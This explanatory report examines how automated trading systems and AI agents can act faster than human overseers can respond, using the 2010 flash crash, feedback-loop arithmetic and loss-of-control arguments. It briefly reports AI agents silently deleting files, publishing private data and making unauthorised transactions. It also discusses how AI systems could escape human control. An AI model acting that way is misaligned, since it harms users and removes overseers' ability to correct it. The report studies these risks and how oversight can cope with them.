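# AI systems that interact faster than humans can monitor them, and the strategic effects of unequal speed limits

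## What is the concern, and how large is the gap in speed?

Automated systems in many fields now deal with one another directly. Trading programs buy from other trading programs, pricing software responds to a rival's pricing software, and AI agents pass work to other AI agents. These exchanges can run far faster than a person can notice or judge them, so a mistake may do its damage before anyone responsible can step in. Slowing the systems down could give people time to intervene, but a firm or country that slows its own systems may lose to a rival that does not.

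The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell very fast and very far, then quickly recovered. The crash lasted about thirty minutes. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts that the official investigation took five months.

Sandberg observed in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Trouble starts when one part of a system speeds up and the part that is supposed to control it does not. A machine acting faster than people is not a problem in itself. A car's airbag controller decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) of the start of a crash, and drivers would not want to have to approve that decision. But engineers had time to work out the airbag's rule in advance, the trigger is narrow, and airbags do not respond to other airbags. The systems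 discussed here mostly lack these features.

### Agents, oversight and delay

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step instruction. Today's agents are usually built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. While a plain chatbot only answers questions, an agent breaks a goal into steps, runs a search or edits a file, reads the result and picks the next step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the difference as one of permission, since agents pursue goals by acting, while earlier systems answered, prepared information or asked before each step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list serious actions by agents, such as silently deleting files, making private data public and carrying out financial transactions that nobody authorised.

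Two phrases describe how people supervise such systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The choice between them is largely a choice about speed. A system that waits for approval can go no faster than the person approving, while a system under a watcher keeps its full speed and is only as safe as the watcher is quick. (Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues include people who give feedback or label training data, and they trace the phrase to three separate traditions, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.)

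People can also review actions afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists this as one of three kinds of oversight that may be necessary, along with intervention during an action and continuous monitoring of the whole system. According to the paper, people must be able to intervene in real time when an action is irreversible, for instance through a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step.

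Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it. In a feedback loop, each system's output becomes another's input and eventually affects the first system again, with the effect growing or shrinking on each pass. A thermostat forms a harmless loop because it pushes the temperature back towards a set point. A dangerous loop forms when one program sells because a price has dropped, its sale lowers the price further, and the lower price triggers a second program to sell.

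### The vocabulary of fast markets

Much of the evidence about fast interacting machines comes from financial markets, so this report uses a few financial terms. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of something, often with a limit on the price. A market maker is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, and earns the small difference between its two prices. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Investors use futures on a share index to bet on the whole market or to insure against its fall. Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold at once without moving the price much, and it depends heavily on market makers staying in the market.

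In high-frequency trading, firms compete on reaction times far below a second. MacKenzie (2014), in *Be grateful for drizzle*, stresses that this trading is entirely automated and involves large numbers of shares and other instruments. Chesterman cites an estimate that high-frequency traders account for around half of all trades. Pasquale, in *Law's Acceleration of Finance*, describes firms that place thousands of orders within fractions of a second, and wants regulators to eliminate many of their strategies.

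These firms pay large sums for small reductions in latency. According to Chesterman, one Chicago company paid US$300 million for a dedicated fibre-optic cable to New Jersey that saved three milliseconds. Signals in such cables travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and MacKenzie reported that by 2014 lasers were starting to carry stock market data through the air instead.

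### Milliseconds to months

The table compares some machine times with human and institutional ones. Three entries are rules of thumb, and only their order of magnitude matters.

| Event | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A trading system buys or sells shares | under 10 milliseconds | Sandberg, for markets around 2010 |
| An airbag controller decides whether to fire | 15–30 milliseconds | Sandberg |
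| A person reacts to a simple, expected signal | a quarter of a second | rule of thumb |
| A language-model agent completes one step | a second to a minute | rule of thumb; varies with model and task |
| A driver makes a decision in traffic | seconds to tens of seconds | Sandberg |
| A person reads and judges an unfamiliar request | minutes or more | rule of thumb |
| A missile flies from Islamabad to Delhi | 5 minutes | Sandberg |
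| A missile flies from Moscow to Washington | 30 minutes | Sandberg |
| US authorities investigate a market crash | 5 months | Chesterman |

A trading system with a latency of 10 milliseconds can respond 25 times in a row while a person reacts once, even if that person already knows what to look for and has a finger on the button. Anyone who has to think first cannot keep up at all. The gap is wider still for institutions. The five months that the authorities spent trying to explain the half-hour were roughly seven thousand times as long as the half-hour itself.

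Language-model agents only partly fit this picture, because a single step usually takes longer than a human reflex. Someone watching one agent could often press a stop button between steps, but could seldom work out in that time whether the last step was a good idea. Agents also run in large numbers.

### Where the concern comes from

The concern that machines could act too fast for humans to oversee them long predates AI agents. Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that even a machine no cleverer than its makers may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, which makes later criticism useless. He was answering people who thought that humans could always intervene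 in a machine they had made. He compared the problem to a driver who hits a wall before he can react to seeing it. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. This can happen even when the factory runs at an ordinary speed, because the bottles pile up before the owner finds out.

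Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses "time compression" to mean the shrinking time that a computation needs, and he distinguishes two gaps that it opens. A cybernetic gap is the difference in speed between a computation and whatever controls it. An ethical gap is the difference between the speed of a computation and the speed at which people can deliberate about what it should aim at. A faster controller can close a cybernetic gap but does much less for an ethical one, because people still need time to understand a new situation and argue about it. He estimates that computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary matter allows, which is a reason to expect both gaps to grow, although communication is already close to the speed of light.

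*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) examines why speed should make accidents worse as well as quicker. Maas borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and concluded that some systems are bound to have accidents however careful their operators are. Such systems are complex, with hidden interactions that operators can only infer, and tightly coupled, with no slack between the parts, so that what happens in one directly affects the next. Maas argues that many AI applications have both properties and run faster than the reactors Perrow had in mind. Errors are then hard to detect and hard to halt in time, and if the interactions are fast enough, keeping a human on the loop is no longer viable.

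Maas makes an exception for algorithms that only advise slow human organisations, such as those courts use in sentencing. Such an algorithm may well be biased, but the organisation's slow pace limits how fast it can do damage and gives people time to discover the bias. The danger therefore depends on how directly a system's output leads to action, and a very fast system may be fairly safe if a slow institution acts on its output. The whole argument rests on analogy with older technologies, and Maas describes his suggestions for prevention as largely speculative.

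Chesterman, a lawyer, argues that many changes people credit to machine intelligence really come from fast and efficient data processing, and that speed alone can turn a lawful activity into a regulatory problem. Divorce records were public for decades, but they stayed private in practice because reading them meant visiting an office and leafing through paper. Searchable databases removed that protection without any change in the law. Competing shops have always been free to watch each other's prices, but software that adjusts prices rapidly may lead to collusion without anyone intending it. Circuit breakers automatically halt activity when a measured quantity, such as a price change, passes a threshold. Chesterman wrote in a 2020 paper that they were "unlikely" to address all the problems of speed, and in the book chapter that followed, *Speed* (2021), that they will not.

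In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the concern to populations of AI agents. They treat feedback loops as one of several sources of instability, and note that these loops also drive slower disasters, including wars and ecological collapses. Flash crashes differ from these in their speed. Competition pushes firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and Hammond and colleagues expect more instability wherever fast-moving AI agents multiply. They cite Maas's paper to support this expectation, so the two should not count as independent findings. They also acknowledge that research on unstable dynamics had mostly looked at small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms.

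By 2026 this point was widely accepted in legal writing about AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that effective oversight is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly when agents and their subagents interact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same mismatch as a problem of span of control, which is how much activity one responsible person can actually supervise.

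### Too quick, too many, too opaque

"Speed" in this literature covers three different difficulties, and arguments about remedies go wrong when they treat them as one.

Some events cause harm before a person can notice, decide and act. Wiener's driver faces this problem, as does anyone watching a high-frequency trading system. Adding staff would not help, because the new people would react no faster.

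Sometimes each event is slow enough for a human to follow, but there are too many to review. Suppose an agent takes one step every ten seconds and a reviewer needs a minute to check each step. The agent produces 360 steps an hour and the reviewer can check 60, so a hundred such agents would need 600 reviewers. These numbers are invented but plausible. In practice, people cope by approving steps without looking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this "approval fatigue" among users whose agents keep asking for permission. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that small actions can each carry little risk but add up to harm. Checking only a sample of steps works badly in such cases, because there may be no single step that a reviewer should have rejected. According to research cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, oversight scales worst for work that is easy to do and hard to verify.

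Some events are also too opaque to understand in time, even for a person who has seen them and could stop them. Wiener compared this to ataxia. Unlike a paralyzed patient, a patient with ataxia has working muscles, but he falls over because he gets no reliable signal about where his limbs are. An overseer who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it is in a similar position. Mitchell and colleagues say that even a simple question about a language-model agent, such as why it chose a particular tool, can be effectively unanswerable, and that the agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

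A compulsory one-second delay before each action could give someone who needs half a second to hit a stop button enough time to do so. But it would slow the agent in the example only from 360 steps an hour to about 327, which is still far more than the reviewer can check. It would do almost nothing for someone who cannot interpret the step at all. These difficulties also compound one another, because an opaque action takes longer to judge, which lowers the number of actions one person can check and raises the delay needed.

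### Fast action and fast development

A separate debate, often in the same words, is about how quickly developers produce new AI models. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, written in 2024 about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), distinguishes several meanings of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may release new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance arrived. AI may speed up the invention of other technologies, including weapons. Society may change faster as a result. Only the first is about systems acting faster than their overseers can follow during an exchange. The remedies differ too, because delaying every stock market order by a fraction of a second would not postpone the next model, and a pause in training new models would not slow the agents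 already in use.

If AI systems did the work of AI development themselves, the speed at which they act would also set the pace of development. Sandberg discusses the extreme version, a "hard take-off" in which AI programs better AI, human contributions matter less with each round, and capability soon outgrows human control. He called this conjectural in 2018, and followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in measuring the speed of such a transition against human decision times. Society can deliberate during a slow transition, may have time only for responses prepared beforehand during a moderate one, and makes decisions too late to matter during a fast one.

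AI Impacts also records objections to the broad argument. The argument would seem to apply to a wide range of technologies, including many that few people think worth worrying about, and it is unclear how much deliberate steering has ever helped civilisation survive. The objection most relevant to fast-acting systems is that AI should speed up the detection of problems and the response to them, as well as the problems themselves. If that is right, the human times in the table matter less than they appear to, because people would no longer be doing the monitoring.

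## How does speed weaken human control?

People can control a machine only if they can finish responding to a problem before its harm is complete. A response has several parts, and each takes time:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Timing starts when something begins to go wrong. Detection lasts until a person notices or an alarm goes off. Understanding means working out what is happening and where it will lead. Deciding means choosing a response and, in most organisations, getting permission for it. Acting lasts until the response takes effect, which may be well after somebody presses the button. The harm time, on the right, runs until the damage is done or, if people could repair it, until it is too late to do so. When a machine speeds up, the harm time usually shrinks while the human times on the left stay the same.

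*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence, but notes that the stages can overlap and that people don't need a full explanation before they intervene. The sum on the left is therefore a cautious estimate. An automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can also be triggered by a warning sign before anyone understands it, and some safeguards block a dangerous action without detecting anything.

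Computer security has had a similar rule for decades. Under this rule, which Schwartau calls time-based security in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, a system is secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction combined. He gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window can be broken with a hammer. The alarm detects a break-in within a second and the police need about two minutes, so the owner should ask how much a thief can take in 121 seconds. For a company network, he assumes ten seconds to detect an intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to the problem and two minutes to fix it, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Times Higher Education printed the same rule in 2000 and advised speeding up detection and reaction, because nobody can measure how long a network's protection will last.

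*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an attack, documented by the security company CrowdStrike, that spread from one machine to another inside a network in 27 seconds. Schwartau's defenders would need nine minutes, about twenty times as long. The paper calls noticing, evaluating, escalating and acting within 27 seconds an "architectural impossibility" for a person. That seems right for a process in which a person must do all four, although the figure comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

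Schwartau's reaction time includes hardly any time for thinking because he wants managers to agree beforehand how to react to each alarm. Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to show what happens without such preparation. The boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If he had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might drown first.

### Automation also slows the people

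Automation can lengthen the time humans take to respond. In 1983, Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Someone who has lost track of what an agent is doing has to work out what it has done before they can judge its latest step.

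People also save time by not trying to understand what an agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An organisation that measures only how quickly its reviewers respond could conclude that they are keeping up with the agent when they have stopped checking its work. This is a position paper, and it describes much of its evidence on long-term loss of skill as early.

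Some organisations keep a person in charge of oversight even when the system plainly acts too fast for that person to oversee it. Sandberg points out that faster drones make the pilot the slowest part of the system, although taking moral responsibility for an action requires time. The pilot is then blamed both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses a legal scholar's term, "liability sponge", for an overseer who is held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent.

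### Growth per round

How fast the harm time shrinks depends on what happens each time the systems respond to each other. Suppose two agents respond to each other every 0.1 seconds, and each round enlarges some deviation by 1%, such as the gap between the actual price and a sensible one, or the number of unnecessary requests in a queue. After *n* rounds, the deviation is 1.01ⁿ times its original size. If a person steps in after 60 seconds, 600 rounds have passed and the deviation is about 390 times its original size. If each round took 10 seconds, only six rounds would have passed and the deviation would have grown by about 6%.

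| Time per round | Rounds in 60 seconds | Size after 60 seconds if each round adds 1% | Size after 60 seconds if each round removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 600 | about 390 times the original | about 0.2% of the original |
| 1 second | 60 | about 1.8 times | about 55% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | about 1.06 times | about 94% |

Suppose the damage becomes serious when the deviation reaches 100 times its original size. This takes 463 rounds, which the fast agents complete in 46 seconds and the slow ones in 77 minutes. A person who needs a minute to respond would be too late to stop the fast agents, but would have more than an hour to spare with the slow ones.

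The last column shows that speed can also help. If each round shrinks the deviation by 1%, the fast agents have almost eliminated it before the person arrives, while the slow ones have barely started. Speed amplifies an interaction's existing tendency to grow or shrink a deviation, so speed alone doesn't determine whether two systems are dangerous together. People can therefore adjust the size of each response as well as its timing. Halving the growth per round to 0.5% cuts the factor of 390 to about 20, and so does halving the person's response time to 30 seconds.

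Losses can compound in real systems, although deviations do not grow at a constant rate forever, because money or computing capacity runs out. Hammond and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy each time. The rewrites formed a chain with no loop back to the start, and the model is now very old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current systems. But software could finish all eight rewrites before an editor had read the first.

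Growth and shrinkage can occur in the same pair of systems. Hammond and colleagues mention a demonstration that put GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop. The outputs were stable from some starting inputs and unstable from others.

The example slows both agents equally, but slowing only the part that makes corrections can do harm. Sandberg compares this to a helmsman who reacts too late and oversteers, so the boat swings back and forth. Suppose a controller subtracts the whole measured deviation in every round. With an up-to-date measurement, the deviation disappears in one round. With a measurement one round old, a deviation of 1 goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and never settles. With a measurement two rounds old, the swings grow: 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3. Each correction would have been right when the measurement was taken. A person who intervenes in the fast loop after a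 minute is using information up to 600 rounds old and may make things worse, unless the intervention is to stop the loop.

### Why several systems are worse than one

A single agent can get stuck in a feedback loop with its surroundings, but loops can form in more places when there are more agents. According to Sandberg, how fast a disturbance grows depends on the strength of the feedback relative to friction and delay. Friction here means the effort or expense of acting and reacting. It slows people down when they trade, write or negotiate, and automated responses remove much of it.

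Agents may also react alike. Hammond and colleagues point out that many agents can buy or sell at once because they follow the same signal with similar strategies, and that the problem could grow if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misreading an unusual event. If their errors are independent, ten or more will misread the same event less than once in a million events. If all 100 run on one model and share its errors completely, all 100 will misread one event in every hundred. Real agents fall between these two cases because their instructions and data differ. When agents share an error, other participants also can't be relied on to notice it and counteract it.

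Agents that learn from each other add another difficulty, because the rule behind each response keeps changing. In Q-learning, a simple and well-studied method, an agent keeps a running score for every action and favours those that score well. A single agent will find the best course of action if modest conditions are met. Several agents with partly conflicting interests may keep adjusting to one another in cycles and never settle. Hammond and colleagues cite research on automated bidding in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Economists like these auctions because bidders do best by bidding their true values, but the automated bidders could fail to converge on those values, and the auction then lost this advantage.

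Learning can also become chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course later. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how common this is in games with fixed, randomly generated payoffs. Each player adjusted its choices according to how well each action would have done against the others' play. Players that forgot quickly, or only weakly favoured their best-scoring actions, settled into a stable pattern. Players with long memories and opposed interests often fell into cycles or chaos. In the most extreme cases, a player's probability of choosing a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which learning reliably settled shrank towards zero.

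This result depends on strong assumptions. The model assigns payoffs at random, unlike real markets and computer networks, and makes every player's payoff depend on every other player. The simulations had to be small, since a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion random numbers, so the conclusion about large games relies on a mathematical approximation.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, changed one of these assumptions and got a more hopeful answer. Their agents use Q-learning but interact only with their neighbours in a network. The paper proves that learning settles if the randomness in each agent's choices exceeds the largest effect that one neighbour can have on the agent's reward, multiplied by the number of neighbours. The total number of agents does not appear in this condition.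 In a ring, every agent has two neighbours however many agents there are. If five thousand agents all interact with each other, each has 4,999 neighbours, and the condition becomes very hard to meet. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents that do not meet it may still settle. Limiting which agents can deal with each other may therefore help as much as limiting how fast they do it. However, Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make networks denser as well as larger and faster.

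Chaos mainly reduces the understanding term in the inequality, because in these models a small error in an overseer's knowledge of the system grows with each learning step, as the deviation does in the worked example. Fast agents take more steps per minute, so a forecast that stays accurate for a day in a slow system might stay accurate for only seconds in a fast one. Whether this applies to present AI agents is an open question. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

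A long calm period is not strong evidence of safety, because a small change, such as the arrival of a few more agents, can abruptly change how the whole system behaves. Hammond and colleagues call this a phase transition. They also mention mathematical models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast parts shifts dramatically, though they say it is not always clear how well such models fit reality.

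### Nobody sees the whole

An AI system can work as its owner intended while contributing to serious harm in the wider network. In the worked example, each agent's log would contain 600 small, reasonable-looking responses, and only someone who could read both logs in order would see the growth. Sandberg distinguishes this kind of emergent misbehaviour, in which the whole malfunctions although its parts work well, from cases where the people in charge cannot keep up and cases where the parts cannot coordinate an action they need to take together.

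Even a single company may lack an overall view of its agents. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. The paper also describes companies in which the security, legal, compliance and personnel departments are each responsible for part of the oversight, but none can enforce it. In another survey, 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, but the person in that role often could not halt a deployment. These figures come from businesses that sell security and related services. If they are roughly right, companies take longer to detect a problem and decide how to respond than any estimate of human reaction time suggests, and longer still when the agents belong to different companies, because the owners must first find each other.

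Sandberg notes that an empire could not hold a province if its army took longer to arrive than the rebels needed to entrench themselves, so emperors gave local governors the power to respond. Fast local controls can likewise respond to disturbances in automated systems when human overseers would be too slow. They work better when a disturbance stays within the area one control covers than when it arises between areas, because no single control covers all of it.

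### From lost time to lost control

AI Impacts makes a four-step argument about existential risk. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes. Faster changes reduce people's ability to meaningfully control events, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. Events could move so fast that humans play a negligible part in them. If humans are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

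This summary omits some of the conditions that must hold for speed to cause a loss of control. Deviations must grow, the harm must arrive before humans respond, and people must be unable to repair it afterwards. These conditions partly answer the objection that the argument would condemn many harmless technologies, since most fast technologies do not meet all three.

Using AI to speed up detection shortens only one part of a person's response time. Suppose the person's 60 seconds consist of 20 to detect, 25 to understand, 10 to decide and 5 to act. Instant detection leaves 40 seconds, or 400 rounds, and the deviation still grows to about 54 times its original size. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how investigators could use public information to spot AI systems escaping control. Because such investigations take hours, days or weeks, the paper concludes that any workable detection system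 must use AI for the first pass, with people interpreting the results and making the decisions. It also accepts that no method fully closes the gap with a fast agent.

If a machine also decides and acts, the gap can nearly disappear. An automatic halt that works within one second would take effect after ten rounds and growth of about 10%. The people in charge then control the system through a rule they wrote in advance, which works as far as they foresaw the problem. Faster automated monitors might extend this control, but Sandberg notes that a decision cannot sensibly come before the evidence for it, so a very fast controller either waits for information or acts on weak signals and makes more mistakes.

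Another objection is that deliberate steering may never have mattered much for the survival of civilisation. Societies get by largely on prices, habits and local repairs that nobody directs as a whole. But AI Impacts counts noticing problems early and adjusting course as part of control, and these ordinary corrections also happen at human speed, because customers need time to complain and courts need time to rule. The objection therefore weakens the argument's final step, which predicts a bad future, more than it weakens the claim that AI systems can act faster than humans can correct them. That final step is already the weakest, because it assumes that humans must stay continually involved and does not show why good choices made beforehand would not be enough.

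AI Impacts also records the view that anyone predicting the destruction of humanity carries a heavy burden of proof. That view is fair, and the mechanism described in this section is not enough to justify such a prediction. We need much less evidence to expect expensive accidents, and the trading crashes already provide some.

### When people can undo the action

Whether people can respond in time depends most on whether the action can be reversed. If an agent moves a file to an archive that keeps it for 30 days instead of deleting it, the owner has 30 days to restore it, even though the move took a few milliseconds. The time before the harm becomes permanent no longer depends on the agent's speed, and it is easily long enough for a person to notice and respond.

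*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope", a class of actions that a machine may take at full speed within stated bounds. The envelope includes only actions that the organisation can reverse within a period it can tolerate, and people audit these actions afterwards. All other actions need approval first, and the machine may not take them if they cannot wait. To reduce the resulting delays, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests using software to trace which of an agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and carry on with the rest. The organisation then has less reason to narrow its oversight.

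People cannot always undo what AI agents have done, particularly when agents interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that once an effect has spread into other systems, stopping its source prevents further damage but does not reverse the earlier consequences. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that both kill switches and rollbacks may fail with AI agents. An owner can cancel an agent's order, but other agents may have bought, sold or sent messages in response, and their owners have no duty to reverse those steps. A series of actions can therefore be irreversible even if each action could be reversed on its own. Published information is also very hard to take back, even if it was released slowly.

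Waiting for human approval can cause permanent harm. If a compromised computer is sending out confidential data, more data is lost for good with every minute spent seeking approval, whereas someone can reconnect a disconnected computer later. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore lists this kind of quarantine among the decisions that a machine should make before anyone can be consulted.

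## What happened when trading programs outran their owners?

The best records of fast machines going wrong come from financial markets, because exchanges log the time of every trade and regulators can demand the data. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs belonging to many firms drove prices down together. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at one brokerage firm, Knight Capital, traded for 45 minutes before staff stopped it.

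The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. MarketWatch printed an edited version of the summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). All times below are US Eastern time.

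### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Share prices were already falling that afternoon on bad news about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also getting scarce in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Waiting buy orders had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

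At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which had said in May that it did not disrupt the markets intentionally. The seller used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

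Selling a fixed share of trading volume keeps a seller from overwhelming the market only if volume shows how much buyers are willing to hold. High-frequency traders were probably among the first to buy the fund's contracts, and they keep what they buy only briefly. When they sold the contracts on, they added to the volume, and the program sold faster in response.

This is a feedback loop of the kind described in the previous section. Let *S* be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, *B* the trading that would have happened anyway, and *m* the number of contracts that change hands for each one the program sells, counting the sale itself and all the resales that follow from it. Then

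$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.09 \times (B + m \times S)$$

Each round takes about a minute and multiplies the effect of earlier selling by 0.09*m*. Suppose *B* is 20,000 contracts a minute. If buyers keep what they buy, *m* is 1 and the program's selling settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute. It settles at about 3,900 if each contract leads to six trades, and at 18,000 if each leads to ten. Above about eleven trades per contract, the selling keeps growing. These inputs are invented, and the real resales would be hard to trace back to the program. But the example shows how a rule that looks moderate can become dangerous when other people's machines change the quantity it follows.

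WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that high-frequency traders at first absorbed the selling for nine minutes, then sold aggressively for three. According to regulators, these traders had built up about 3,300 contracts and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes.

Then the high-frequency traders began trading mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The buy orders still waiting had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, even though trading volume was high. The price fell by another 1.7% in those 14 seconds.

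At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, triggers when a chain of automatic orders would push the price too far at once. The limit for the E-Mini was six index points, roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened the market as it does each morning, with an auction that sets a single starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

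Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, so the pause may have helped mainly because it broke the chain of trades and let buy orders gather before trading resumed. The regulators' staff credited it with easing the selling pressure and bringing in buyers. But this was one pause in one market, and nobody can know whether the price would have turned at about the same time without it. CME Group (2010) had told the US Senate in May that its markets "functioned properly" that day, but that description fits the E-Mini better after the pause than in the four minutes before it.

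The selling program kept going after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51. It was selling more than twice as fast as before, yet prices were rising rapidly. Its sales therefore cannot explain the fall by themselves. They did the most damage when hardly anyone was willing to hold the contracts.

### Shares for a cent

The worst prices came in individual shares, after the E-Mini had started to recover. The fall had spread from Chicago through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is more expensive. Arbitrage traders bought E-Minis while selling the matching shares, or units of SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index. This usually keeps prices in the two markets close together, but on 6 May it passed the selling pressure on to the stock market, and SPY fell by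 over 6% in four and a half minutes.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their systems to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could see what was happening. At about 2:45, many of these systems paused, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They told the regulators that they had wondered whether the prices came from faulty data, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether something catastrophic had happened without their knowing. Some firms resumed on worse terms, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

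Each of these pauses made sense for the firm that had built it, but together they removed the buyers. Orders to sell at any available price, many from small investors who had told their brokers to sell after a fall, were then matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers post only because exchange rules require them to quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent and were back at about $39.50 by 2:50. Shares in some other companies sold for as much as $100,000.

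Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about two billion shares changed hands, over 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from that level. By about 3:00, most prices had returned to normal. The Dow, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348.

That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body cancelled all trades that were at least 60% off and let trades that were 50% off stand. Cancellation can help a market, but the prospect of it had also given firms a reason to stop trading, because a firm that bought a share at an absurd price and sold it elsewhere could be left with only the sale still valid. Several participants told the regulators that the choice of cut-off had not been transparent. The SEC later approved clearer cancellation rules and automatic pauses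 for individual shares.

### Was speed to blame?

The fund's program was not fast by trading standards, since it worked from the previous minute's volume. Suspicion fell on the high-frequency traders, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) tested that suspicion with unusually good data. The data covered every regular E-Mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May 2010, across more than 15,000 accounts. Each record included the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted an offer already waiting.

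The researchers sorted accounts by behaviour because E-Mini traders have no formal titles. They used only the three days before the crash, so an account's trading on 6 May could not affect its label. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of those days, held on average no more than 5% of its daily trading volume at the close, and kept its holdings very close to their closing level throughout the day. They labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, 189 on an average day, market makers.

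They then asked how each group's holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and whether this relationship was different while prices were collapsing. It was different for the ordinary market makers, but the researchers found no significant change overall for the high-frequency traders. These traders also didn't leave in a panic, although their share of trading fell from 34% before the crash to about 29% on the day.

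High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500, while the fund was selling 75,000. The fast traders unloaded 2,000 contracts before the pause, while longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more than they bought in those thirteen minutes. This evidence suggests that the fast traders were never going to absorb the sale, and that their own selling was too small to account for the whole fall.

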